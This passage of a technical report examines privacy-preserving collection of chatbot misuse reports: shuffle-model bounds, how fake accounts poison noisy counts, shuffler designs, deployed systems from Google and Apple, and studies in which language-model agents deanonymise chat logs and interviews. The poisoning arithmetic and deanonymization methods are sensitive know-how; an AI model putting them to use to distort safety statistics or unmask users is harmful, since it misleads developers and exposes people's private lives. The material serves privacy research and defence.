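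Even without watching the network, an attacker could try to identify which of the million shuffled reports belongs to a particular user. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, prove that the chance of success is at most e^ε0/n, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how every user's report is generated. For n = 1,000,000, the limit is 0.3% at ε0 = 8 and about 0.005% at ε0 = 4.

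The flag example shows where the 0.3% comes from. Suppose the target is the only user whose flag is "yes", and the attacker knows this. Her phone almost certainly sends "yes", and about 335 other phones do so by mistake. All these reports look the same, so the attacker has a chance of roughly 1 in 336 of picking hers.

This limit concerns a report's position, not its contents. If all million reports were "no", the attacker would know what the target sent but not which report was hers. Position hardly matters for a single yes/no flag, but it matters when a report contains something else worth reading, because an attacker who finds the report can read that too.

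The bound also requires noise on the whole report. Su and colleagues give the example of an anonymous vote in which one voter is certain to choose candidate A or B and everyone else is certain to choose another candidate. An attacker can identify that voter's ballot however well the shuffler mixes. A misuse report that includes the phone's language and software version without noise has the same weakness if only one user in the batch has that combination. The wording of a conversation is usually enough to identify its author. The phone should either leave such labels out or treat each combination as one entry on a list and randomise the whole entry.

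### How far false reports move the count

Poisoning distorts the result instead of compromising users' privacy. A competitor might want a developer's system to look dangerous, and criminals might want the kind of misuse they commit to look rare.

To correct for the noise, the developer subtracts nq and divides by 1 − 2q, where q is the probability of a wrong flag. If an existing user changes her report from "no" to "yes", the estimate therefore rises by

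1 / (1 − 2q) = (e^ε0 + 1) / (e^ε0 − 1).

This is about 4 at ε0 = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at ε0 = 8. The developer scales the count up because it expects every report to be noised, but a false report skips the noise and still gets scaled. If the attacker adds a new account instead of changing an old one, n also grows by one and the developer subtracts a little more. Each fake "yes" then counts for e^ε0/(e^ε0 − 1), which is about 2.5 at ε0 = 0.5.

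Shuffling reduces the effect of each fake report because it allows weaker noise. For a final ε of 0.87, a fake "yes" adds about 1.7 people to the estimated count in the local model and 1.0 with a shuffler. But even with a shuffler, a thousand fake accounts turn a true count of 1,000 into 2,000. Since the typical error is only 18, the developer would be sure that the count had doubled but couldn't tell from the batch whether misuse had.

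Pushing the count down is much harder at ε0 = 8. Each additional fake "no" lowers the estimate by 1/(e^ε0 − 1), or about one three-thousandth of a person, so an attacker would need about three million fake accounts to hide 1,000 true flags. At ε0 = 0.5, 650 fake accounts would be enough. People who misuse the system can hide more easily by tampering with the classifier on their own phones.

Long lists of categories give each fake account more influence. With the correction for randomised response that Wang and colleagues state in their 2020 paper, a fake report for one entry on a list of B entries adds

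(e^ε0 + B − 2) / (e^ε0 − 1)

to that entry's count. At ε0 = 8, this is still close to 1 for a list of seventeen. It is 1.3 for a thousand entries, 4.4 for ten thousand and about 340 for a million, so on the longest list three fake accounts could create a thousand reports of one jailbreak prompt. RAPPOR, which sends one bit for every entry, has a different flaw. An honest user has only one true entry, but a fake one can send a 1 for every entry that the attacker wants to promote.

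Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2021) that attackers can distort any local protocol with one round of reports, not just randomised response, much more than they could by lying about their own data. According to the bounds that Dong and colleagues quote, m malicious users among n can shift the estimated share of a category by an amount of the order of (m/n)/ε0, ignoring logarithmic factors. The privacy noise from honest users shifts it by about 1/(ε0√n). These are equal when m is about √n, so among a million users, roughly a thousand attackers can do as much damage as the privacy noise. When the error is summed over d categories, the attackers' influence grows by a further factor of √d.

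### Why fake reports are hard to remove

A developer that discovers a network of fake accounts would normally delete everything those accounts had sent. After a shuffle it can't, because it doesn't know which reports came from them. The shuffler could reject suspicious senders before releasing the batch, for instance when thousands of reports arrive from one network address, but this could also block honest phone users, many of whom share addresses.

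Anonymity also lets users report more than once. Dong and colleagues call the result "poisoning amplification". If 1,000 of a million users are malicious and each sends ten reports, the share of false reports in the batch rises from 0.1% to about 1%. In their simulations with 10,000 users, shuffling resisted poisoning better than the local model when everyone sent one report, but this advantage shrank quickly as the attackers sent more.

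Statistical methods can remove only part of the distortion caused by fake reports. *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) simulated attacks in which 10% of users were fake and tried to promote a few categories. The attackers gained much less when the developer ignored all estimates too small to be statistically significant. Two more elaborate methods for recovering the honest frequencies brought no further improvement. But ignoring small estimates would be a poor policy for misuse data, because a small count may be the first sign of a new kind of misuse.

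### Shufflers that add the noise themselves

Fake accounts gain extra influence because they can skip the noise, and colluding users weaken everyone else's protection because their noise no longer helps hide other people's reports. Murakami and colleagues solve both problems by moving the noise from the phones to the shuffler. In their protocol, mentioned earlier, phones send their true entries encrypted, and the shuffler discards some at random and adds a random number of dummies for each category. The shuffler can add dummies without reading any real report because anybody can encrypt with the developer's public key. The developer counts each category, subtracts the average number of dummies and corrects for the discarded reports.

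Every fake report now adds exactly 1 to the expected count, regardless of ε or the length of the list. The developer can also collude with any number of users without raising ε for the others, because users' reports contain none of the noise.

The counts are more accurate too. For ε = 0.87 and δ = 10^-8, the formulas in the paper give an average of about 41 dummies per category if the shuffler discards nothing, and a typical error of about 3 people. Randomised response had an error of 18. In a test on US census data with 602,156 people and 915 categories, at ε = 1, all seven existing shuffle protocols failed on the unpopular categories. The new method gave usable estimates for all but the last two, which contained six and two people. This accuracy on small categories would help a developer looking for rare kinds of misuse.

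If the shuffler also discards about 65% of the reports, the method achieves δ = 0, a setting in which ordinary single-message shuffling provides no benefit. The error for a category with 1,000 users then rises to about 43 people, mostly because the count is estimated from a sample of the reports.

Users then have to trust the shuffler to add the dummies as well as to keep its records private. A lazy or dishonest shuffler could leave out the dummies, and the batch would then have no differential privacy, even if the two parties never communicated. The earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2020) is a compromise in which phones still add some noise and the shuffler also adds random dummies. When Murakami and colleagues tested it with one dummy for every two users, the squared error was 2.25 times as large, and collusion with users still raised ε, though by much less than without the dummies.

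If the shuffler is independent and well audited, adding the noise there gives more accurate counts and resists fake accounts. If users doubt the shuffler, their phones need to add the noise.

### Shuffling inside a sealed processor

If the shuffler runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), outsiders can check that it adds its dummies. The developer could then host the shuffler on its own server, without a second organisation.

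The administrators of that server may still see, from outside the program, which parts of the memory it uses and how often it repeats each step. Murakami and colleagues show that simply running the augmented shuffler in a TEE would therefore reveal the number of dummies in each category, because the program repeats a loop once for each dummy and reserves memory to match. An observer could then remove the noise by subtracting these numbers from the published counts.

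Their solution makes the program's visible behaviour independent of the secret numbers. In the basic version, the program reserves the same number of places for every category, always more than it is likely to need. It fills each place with either a dummy or a blank, using operations that look identical from outside. It then shuffles with an algorithm whose memory accesses don't depend on the data, and the server then discards the blanks. A faster version varies the number of blanks at random, which reveals a little information to the administrators. Its guarantee therefore has two values of ε, for example 1 against the administrators and 0.1 against everyone who sees only the published result.

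For 100 million users and 100 million categories, these algorithms needed at most 16 hours on Intel's SGX processors. Counting in the TEE and adding central noise would have taken about 270 days, because the program has to access every counter for every report to hide which one it is changing.

This comparison reverses when the list is short. With sixteen misuse categories, touching every counter takes sixteen steps per report, and a developer with a TEE could count the reports inside it and add central noise, without shuffling. Murakami and colleagues found the central method faster when both the users and the categories numbered a thousand or fewer.

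A TEE moves trust to the processor's manufacturer and to whoever checks the program. Murakami and colleagues do not cover attacks that measure how long the program runs, although they say a constant running time would prevent them. Because the phones in their system add no noise, a successful attack on the processor exposes the true reports.

### One report per account

None of these shufflers stops one person from sending a hundred reports. Anonymous credentials do, without telling the developer who sent what. The best-known system is Privacy Pass, which lets a website give tokens to visitors who have passed a check, such as a puzzle that is hard for bots, and accept the tokens later without recognising the visitor. Meta's de-identified telemetry uses the same idea for technical data from its apps. For weekly misuse reports, it would work roughly like this:

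1. The phone picks a long random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. It logs in and sends the disguised number. The developer checks that the account hasn't had a token this week and signs what it has received.
3. The phone removes the disguise. The signature now fits the original number, which the developer has never seen.
4. The phone attaches the number and the signature to its report. The recipient checks the signature and refuses any number that has come up before.

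This adds one exchange per week and a small amount of computation. The developer knows which accounts have fetched a token, but this is harmless if every phone fetches one, whether or not it has anything to report. Phones should fetch the token well before they send the report, because a token that comes back seconds later is easy to match to its account. Users also need a way to check that the developer signs everyone's token with the same key. Otherwise the developer could sign one user's token with a special key and recognise her report after the shuffle.

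Tokens are awkward to combine with dummy reports. If real reports carry tokens and dummies don't, the developer can tell them apart and remove the noise. The shuffler therefore has to check and strip the tokens before it mixes the batch, and after that nothing prevents a dishonest shuffler from inventing reports.

The developer can also issue itself as many tokens as it wants, so tokens don't protect against many accounts run by the developer unless someone else issues the tokens or audits their number. Against outsiders, tokens are only as good as the checks on new accounts. If a fake account costs an attacker one dollar, sending a thousand false misuse flags a week costs a thousand dollars in the first week and nothing in later weeks, until someone finds and closes the accounts.

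## Systems already collecting noisy or aggregated reports

Google and Apple have collected noisy reports from browsers and phones for years. Four of their systems are relevant to collecting misuse data: Prochlo, a Google design from 2017; the statistics behind Covid-19 exposure alerts; Apple's polling of devices about AI prompts; and a planned system for Android's on-device safety classifiers. At least two of the four use secure aggregation instead of shuffling. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that reveals the sum of many reports to a server, but no individual report.

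### Prochlo

RAPPOR, the bit-flipping method mentioned earlier, processed up to billions of reports a day in Google's Chrome browser. *PROCHLO* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers couldn't get a useful answer from it in a substantial fraction of cases. Even with a billion reports, the noise could hide something a million people had reported. Prochlo was an attempt to do better, and its three steps (encode, shuffle, analyse) are the origin of the shuffle model.

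Prochlo can carry any short record, such as which app used which system function. The user's device first encodes the record by leaving out identifying details, and it may add noise or split the record into fragments. It then encrypts the result in two layers, the outer for the shuffler and the inner for the developer. The shuffler collects a batch of reports for perhaps a day, then strips and mixes them as described earlier.

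The shuffler also throws away rare reports. Each report carries a "crowd ID", for example a hash of the word or app it concerns. In most of the experiments, the shuffler removed a random number of reports from each crowd, about 10 on average, and forwarded the rest only if at least 20 remained, so a crowd needed around 30 reports to get through.

This random removal gives ε = 2.25 with δ at one in a million. The guarantee doesn't depend on amplification by shuffling, which nobody had yet proved. It covers adding or removing one report. Replacing one word with another changes two crowds, and by a rough calculation the same noise gives an ε of about 3.3 in that case.

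Bittau and colleagues also found a way to collect text that isn't on any list. The phone encrypts the text with a key computed from the text itself, so two phones with the same text produce the same ciphertext. Each phone attaches a different share of the key. Anyone with twenty shares can reconstruct the key, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. A developer could use this to discover jailbreak prompts, each of which would become readable once about 30 people had pasted it. If only a few people had used a prompt, the shuffler and the developer couldn't read it even by colluding, unless somebody guessed its wording.

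Users have to trust the shuffler to be independent of the developer, or trust a sealed processor. Bittau and colleagues built a shuffler for Intel's SGX, which at the time had only 92 megabytes of protected memory, far less than a batch needs. Their algorithm moves the data through this memory in small encrypted pieces and hides from the server's owner where each report ends up. It shuffled 10 million reports in 12 minutes and 200 million in about four hours. The experiments with users' data ran on ordinary shufflers, so they didn't test the whole system together.

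In the main experiment, 10 million simulated users each reported one word from online discussions. The sample contained 91,260 different words. Prochlo recovered 21,972 of them, and RAPPOR recovered 240 at ε = 2. A fixed threshold of 20, without the random removal, recovered 28,821, so the formal guarantee reduced the number recovered by about a quarter. Most of the words Prochlo missed were too rare to pass a threshold of that size.

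Another experiment split people's YouTube histories into groups of three consecutive views. A model trained on these fragments predicted the next video with about 90% of the accuracy of a model trained on full histories. The method had no formal privacy guarantee and relied on the argument that three views of very popular videos can't both identify and embarrass a person. Most conversations split into fragments that short would be useless for learning what a new scam is.

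### Exposure Notification Private Analytics

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that alerted people who might have been near someone infected. Health authorities needed to know how well it worked, for instance how many alerts phones displayed. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how a phone whose owner had agreed to take part reported this:

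1. The phone turns its data into a list of 0s and 1s, in which each position stands for a range of values. It flips each entry with a probability of about one in 3,000, which corresponds to a local ε of 8.
2. It splits the list into two random-looking halves and encrypts each half for a different server. It attaches a cryptographic proof that every entry is 0 or 1.
3. Apple or Google receives the encrypted halves, checks that they come from a genuine device, removes the address and the exact time, and forwards the halves in batches.
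4. The US National Cancer Institute adds up one set of halves. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, adds up the other.
5. The MITRE Corporation combines the two sums and gives the health authority the total.

Nobody sees an individual list unless the Cancer Institute and ISRG collude. Even then, they would see only noisy lists without names, and they would need Apple's or Google's help to identify the senders. A nonprofit and a government agency can therefore realistically run such a service together, and a developer looking for a trustworthy shuffler could copy the arrangement.

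The system has no shuffler, but its white paper bases the privacy guarantee on amplification by shuffling, citing theorems by Balle, Cheu, Erlingsson, Feldman and their colleagues. The guarantee for a shuffled batch also covers the sum, because anyone who had the batch could add it up, so the sum can't reveal more than the batch. The table gives Apple and Google's figures for ε, calculated at a δ of one in a million, along with the average number of flips per entry and the typical error, which follow from the noise.

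| Phones reporting | Phones that flip a given entry | ε after adding up | Typical error per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 8.00 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 1.02 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 335 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,354 | 0.07 | 58 |

With 10,000 phones there is no amplification, because the chance that no phone flips a given entry is about 3%, far more than δ allows. With 100,000 phones, a local ε of 8 exceeds the limit of the earlier formula, but the exact calculation still gives a useful guarantee. With a million phones, the formula would give an ε of 0.80, more than three times Apple and Google's 0.23.

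The published figures guarantee weaker privacy than they appear to. A δ of one in a million isn't far below 1/n when a million or more phones take part. The local ε is also 8 only if one entry changes. A user who moves from one range to another changes two entries, which raises the local ε to 16 and, by a rough calculation, the 0.23 to about 0.3. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* points out that the white paper doesn't specify how many totals the system computes, how few users may take part, or whether ε covers one report or a person's whole participation.

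According to Ted, Google's keyboard, Gboard, discovers new words with a local ε of 10 and a final ε of 0.32 (δ = 10^-10) for each word, and a user contributes at most 60 words in 60 days. Adding the final ε values gives a total of up to about 19 for everything a user sends in that time.

Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, describes what ISRG learned from running its part of the system. The two aggregation servers ran in separate clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that neither company held both halves. One program had to exchange credentials four times to reach a file in the other cloud, and a mistake in any exchange could have created a security hole.

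Testing was difficult too, because a wrong intermediate result looks like a right one. Engineers had to build versions of the phone software with the noise switched off, and each full test involved at least three organisations. A developer who used this method for misuse data would face the same problem, because if the count of phishing reports suddenly fell to zero, nobody could open a few reports to see what had gone wrong.

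### Apple's polls about AI prompts

Many features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools, run on the user's device, so Apple doesn't otherwise see the text users enter. One of them, Genmoji, draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how Apple learns which descriptions are popular. Apple uses the popular descriptions to test whether changes to its models improve the results for typical requests.

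Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have received a particular fragment of a prompt. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, which may name a different fragment or report no match. The reply reaches Apple without an IP address or anything else that Apple could link to an account. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part. Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a term only when hundreds of people use it.

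Apple published neither ε nor the number of devices it polls. If a million devices each sent a yes/no reply with a local ε of 4, the typical error would be about 138 people, and a term would need about 400 users to stand out clearly from the noise. That would be consistent with "hundreds", but so would many other combinations of ε and device count.

The replies are short, noisy and anonymous, as in the shuffle model. But Apple doesn't mention an independent shuffler, so users may have to trust Apple to discard the addresses. Ted notes that Apple's older statistics on typing and browsing also went through a de-identification and shuffling step. The ε values Apple published for those statistics, between 2 and 16 per user per day, exclude any privacy gain from that step.

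### Votes for synthetic messages

For summaries and writing tools, which handle whole sentences and emails, Apple needed a different method because polling for fragments isn't effective on longer text. Apple doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that hardly any two people write the same email, so there is nothing to count. The replacement works as follows:

1. A language model writes a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. It does this without seeing any user's email.
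2. Apple computes an embedding of each message and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings of a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
4. The device sends a noisy vote for that message.
5. Apple keeps the messages with the most votes. It can also create variations, for example by replacing tennis with soccer, and hold another vote.

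The emails never leave the device, and Apple gets a set of realistic messages on which it can test or train its models. In 2025 it used this method in beta versions of its software and planned to extend the polling to several image and writing tools. In a privacy notice dated September 2026, Apple states that it may collect aggregated trends about content that Apple Intelligence processes, again only from people who have opted in. It again gives no ε.

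A developer could use the same voting method to sort misuse that people describe in their own words. The developer would write synthetic examples of many kinds of scam, and each device would vote for the one closest to a flagged conversation, or for "none of these". Unlike with a fixed list of categories, the developer could make the examples more specific each round.

However, Apple's method could miss rare kinds of misuse. It resembles Private Evolution, a published algorithm in which real data points vote for synthetic ones over several rounds. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) proves that the usual versions can miss a constant fraction of the clusters in the data, even when the clusters are clearly separate. The selection between rounds causes this, whether the algorithm keeps the candidates with the most votes or draws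 them at random.

McMillan and colleagues propose a selection step that accounts for the distances between candidates, and they prove that it finds every cluster above a certain size. Ignoring constant factors, that size is about 4,300 people out of a million at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8. The step may also find smaller clusters, such as a new scam with 1,000 users, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### The aggregation system behind Apple's statistics

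Apple hasn't said which system adds up the Genmoji replies and the votes, but it has described one it uses for similar purposes. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how the Photos app learns what people photograph at popular places. A device picks one past photo at random and turns its place and subject into a list of bits. It flips some of the bits and splits the list between two servers, much like the phones in the pandemic system. Each server releases its sum only after a minimum number of devices have contributed, which Apple set at 150,000.

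Apple first tried local noise alone and could find only the most prominent patterns. With aggregation, it learned the frequencies of 4.5 million combinations of place and subject. Ted lists the guarantee as ε = 1 with δ = 1.5 × 10^-7, but here too Apple doesn't specify whether it covers one photo or everything a user sends.

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate design from Apple. Each device decides at random whether to take part, and those that do send their reports through relays that hide the sender. With a local ε of 4 and 10,000 reports, exact calculation gives a final ε of 0.61. If those reports come from a secret random 2% of a much larger population, ε falls below 0.02. The sampling adds no protection against an attacker who can see which phones transmit.

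Random participation greatly reduces traffic, but it suits common events better than rare ones. Suppose 2% of a million phones report, at a local ε of 4, on a kind of misuse that involves 1,000 people. Only about 20 of those people will be in the sample. When the result is scaled up to all the phones, the estimate is typically off by about 1,000 people, compared with 138 if every phone reports.

### Android SafetyCore

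SafetyCore is an Android service that classifies unwanted content on the phone when an app asks it to. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the service doesn't send the content or the results to Google's servers, so Google's engineers can't easily tell how often the classifiers are right. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), Gascón and Raykova announced a system that will let them measure this without revealing any individual phone's data. Of the four systems, this one is the closest to safety telemetry for AI.

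Among other things, the engineers want to measure the true positive rate, the share of unwanted items that a classifier catches. Besides counting warnings, the phone needs some sign of whether each one was correct, such as whether the user dismissed it. Missed items are even harder to detect. Gascón and Raykova don't specify what data the phones will send. A count of misuse flags for a chatbot would likewise not show how many of them are wrong.

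Google's earlier versions of secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. If ten phones become available per second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have lost their connection. In the new system, each phone sends a single message.

The description matches Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, a protocol from the same group at Google, although the announcement doesn't name it. Simplified, the two descriptions together give these steps:

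1. A small committee of phones creates a public key. Each member keeps one piece of the matching decryption key.
2. A reporting phone hides its list of numbers with a short secret key of its own. It encrypts that key with the committee's public key and sends everything to the server in one message.
3. The server adds up the hidden lists, and also adds up the encrypted keys without opening them. The sum of the keys unlocks the sum of the lists but no single list.
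4. The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, and the server unlocks the total. The total contains added noise for differential privacy.

A phone's upload for a list of 100,000 numbers is under 500 kilobytes, and the server takes about 0.4 seconds to process it. Processing uploads from a million phones would therefore take one processor nearly five days, though many machines could share the work. The committee members do little work, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of the list.

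Users have to trust that more than half of the committee is honest. Bell-Clark and colleagues assume a committee of 100 in their tests. If an attacker controlled 10% of all phones, a randomly chosen committee of that size would practically never have a dishonest majority. At 43%, the highest estimate cited earlier for fake accounts on X, the attacker would get half or more of the seats about one time in ten. A dishonest server could also count one phone's message several times, so a second group has to check for this. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the committee's workload.

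As a second layer of protection, Google runs the server's part in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so phones can check which program the server runs (attestation) before they send anything. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding weaknesses in TEEs. An attacker who broke into Google's would find only encrypted contributions, because the data becomes readable only after it has been summed and includes the noise.

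Google has already deployed two earlier generations of secure aggregation. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes how Android uses secure aggregation to reveal only totals from many devices. Google also uses TEEs to compute statistics about its Recorder app. Gascón and Raykova write that SafetyCore "will leverage" the new system, but they give no ε, number of participating phones or measurements.

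### When a sum can replace a shuffled batch

For a yes/no misuse flag, secure aggregation and shuffling both reveal only the total. They are also equivalent for a fixed list of categories. With secure aggregation, each phone sends a row of 0s with a single 1 in the position of its category, and the sum of the rows gives the number of reports in each category. Counting a shuffled batch of category names gives the same numbers.

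The two methods differ once a report has several parts. Suppose each phone reports both a misuse category and a model version. In a shuffled batch the two stay together, so the developer can see whether fraud reports rose only in the newest version. If the phones send two separate rows, the sums show how many reports concerned fraud and how many concerned the newest version, but not how many concerned both. To count those, the phones would need one position for every combination of category and version. With 16 categories and 20 versions, adding a field for 50 countries would bring the total to 16,000 positions.

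Aggregation also can't reveal an entry that isn't already on the list, whereas Prochlo can when many people send the same text. Geoghegan mentions a later system, Poplar, that uses two servers in a similar arrangement to find popular strings. Like the counting methods described earlier, it counts strings together only if they are identical.

Shuffled and summed reports need different defences against false data. In a shuffled batch, the developer can see that a report contains the number 1,000 where only 0 or 1 is possible, and delete it. In a sum, nobody sees the individual numbers, so one phone sending false data could add a thousand cases of fraud to the total. The pandemic system and Apple's Photos system therefore require proof that each contribution is valid. Neither defence catches a false report of 1, because 1 is a valid value.

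For ratings and other numbers, aggregation is more accurate than shuffling one message per phone. Suppose a million phones each send a rating between 0 and 1. Talwar and colleagues show that if each phone adds random noise of about 0.005, the noise in the sum is about 5, which is enough for ε = 1 with δ = 10^-8. Their proof requires that nobody sees the individual noisy ratings. If both servers failed, a phone's own noise would give practically no protection, because it barely changes the rating.

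The four systems compare like this:

| System | Does it follow the shuffle model? | Where the noise comes from | Published ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prochlo | Yes in design, though most of its tests relied on the shuffler's noise | The shuffler, and optionally the device | 2.25 in the main experiment |
| Pandemic statistics | No, it adds reports up, but its guarantee uses the shuffling theorems | The device | Local 8; 0.23 for a million phones |
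| Apple's polls and votes | It resembles the model, but Apple names no shuffler | The device | None |
| SafetyCore statistics | No, it will add reports up | Added to the total | None |

No publicly known system collects reports of chatbot misuse through a shuffler. One likely reason is that the companies with the most misuse to count run hosted chatbots and already have the conversations. Apple's polls measure which requests to an AI system are popular, not which are harmful. SafetyCore's statistics will cover harmful content, but not what people ask of a chatbot. Ted's list also includes a safety classifier that Google trained on differentially private synthetic data. The classifier checks a language model's output on phones. Google didn't report the privacy parameters.

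## Studies of chat logs: why conversations resist anonymisation

Google's and Apple's systems collect counts, votes and short entries, but a developer needs the conversations themselves to find out how a new scam works. Even after shuffling, the text often identifies its author, because people tell chatbots about their lives and return to the same subjects month after month.

### What people tell chatbots

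Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. The median user disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. Few people state outright who they are. Of the messages with personal information, 1.5% included an age and 0.3% a gender, while a quarter concerned jobs or education and about 12% concerned moods and states of mind.

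Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found health information in 21% of the same donors' conversations. The language model that sorted the conversations rated the privacy risk as high or extreme in 3.6% of conversations, for instance because of a stigmatised illness or a precise location. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data of some kind in 35% of conversations.

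*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. A commercial detector, run on a sample of 5,000 conversations, found personal details in more than 70% of queries, even though WildChat's curators had already used a tool to remove them. That figure overstates the danger, since the detector also counts characters in stories and mistakes some computer code for web addresses. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

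In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*), 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking them above emails and social media posts. Even so, 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Each participant also judged 30 invented cases of somebody sharing their chats. Neither the purpose of the sharing nor whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made a detectable difference. Participants found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented, if the chats were anonymous, or if personal details had been removed. A promise of anonymity is therefore likely to win users over, so it matters whether the developer can keep it.

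### Finding the author of an anonymous chat

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, carried out what amounts to a test of a shuffler for conversations. They studied proxies, services that pass prompts on to a chatbot company without the user's name, address or timing. The company still sees the text, and it may have older conversations from the time when the same person was logged in. The test went like this:

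1. The researchers took 172,509 WildChat conversations by about 25,000 users, and 3,989 conversations between 146 programmers and their coding agents.
2. They treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and gave the attacker older conversations with the authors' identities.
3. They computed an embedding of every conversation and matched each anonymous one to the closest known one.
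4. They rejected matches that weren't close enough, because some anonymous authors were new and had no older conversations to match.

With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly accepted at most 10% of new users, it correctly identified 50 to 75% of the known programmers in at least one conversation. It identified up to 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing identified at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users.

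The result for programmers rests on only about 30 people, who probably returned to the same projects repeatedly. If half of the users were new, the WildChat attack would wrongly match about one new user for every known user it correctly identified. However, the attack had little text to work with, since the median WildChat conversation contains only 45 words from the user.

An attacker can also group anonymous conversations by author without identifying the author. Pham and colleagues did this much better than simple baselines on both collections, though far from perfectly. Grouping is dangerous because a remark that reveals who wrote one conversation then reveals who wrote all the others in the group.

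Even without a match, the text reveals what kind of person wrote it. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users described themselves, then had an open language model guess each user's country, gender and age from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines missed cases and false ones and equals 1 for perfect guesses. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer. For the median user, the first 5% of the history was enough. Some guesses were easy, such as identifying Brazilians because they wrote in Portuguese. The errors followed stereotypes. The model classified nearly half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and put none of the users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. People who don't fit the stereotypes keep their traits private but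 may be given a false profile.

### Putting names to interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI system asked people about their use of AI at work. Within weeks, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a language model search the web for the research discussed in the 24 interviews where scientists seemed to describe published work. The model found the publication in six cases. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents to process. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have only one author. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

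Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection and misidentified two others. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. Since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the participants were, all these figures depend on the researchers' own checks.

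Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews with known identities, based on public facts about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. Three open-weight models named the right person in 15 to 28% of cases without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. All of these people had websites or articles about them, so the rate for ordinary chatbot users should be lower.

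*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a case in which an agent correctly identified a user from real ChatGPT logs, although the names had been masked. Hints about a place and an employer left a large group of candidates. The user's role and research topic narrowed the group to one field, and remarks about publications left a few people. The dates of events in the chats fitted only one of their public career histories, that of a member of the small research group that had supplied the logs. One case cannot show how often this works, but no single clue would have identified the user.

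A bigger crowd does surprisingly little to prevent re-identification. Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, after removing names and links from the accounts. With one wrong match in ten allowed, the attack found 68% of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. By comparison, a crowd 89 times as large would divide the ε of a shuffled yes/no flag by about nine. The people in this test had publicly linked their two accounts, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such people are easier to find than most.

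Sometimes a conversation can be identified without piecing together clues, because someone else already has a copy. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites and recorded what data the pages sent out. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. Fifteen sent out the chat's web address or identifier, and several disclosed names or email addresses. Anyone who has a copy of a conversation with a name attached can find that conversation in a shuffled batch by searching for the same words.

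### Adding noise to text

Shuffling alone leaves the text recognisable, so the phone would have to add noise to it. The local parameter ε0 limits how much the probability of sending any given message can differ between two possible inputs, to a factor of at most e^ε0. A misuse flag has only two possible inputs, "yes" and "no", but a conversation could be a question about chemotherapy or a request for a phishing email. Even if two conversations have no words in common, at a low ε0 the phone must be almost equally likely to send any given text for both, so what it sends can depend very little on what the user wrote.

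Researchers have tried three main ways of adding the noise:

- Word replacement swaps each word for a randomly chosen one and favours words with similar meanings.
- Private rewriting has a language model paraphrase the text. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, and the more evenly it spreads its choices, the lower the ε.
- Noisy embeddings turn the whole text into a list of numbers, add noise to the numbers and turn the result back into text.

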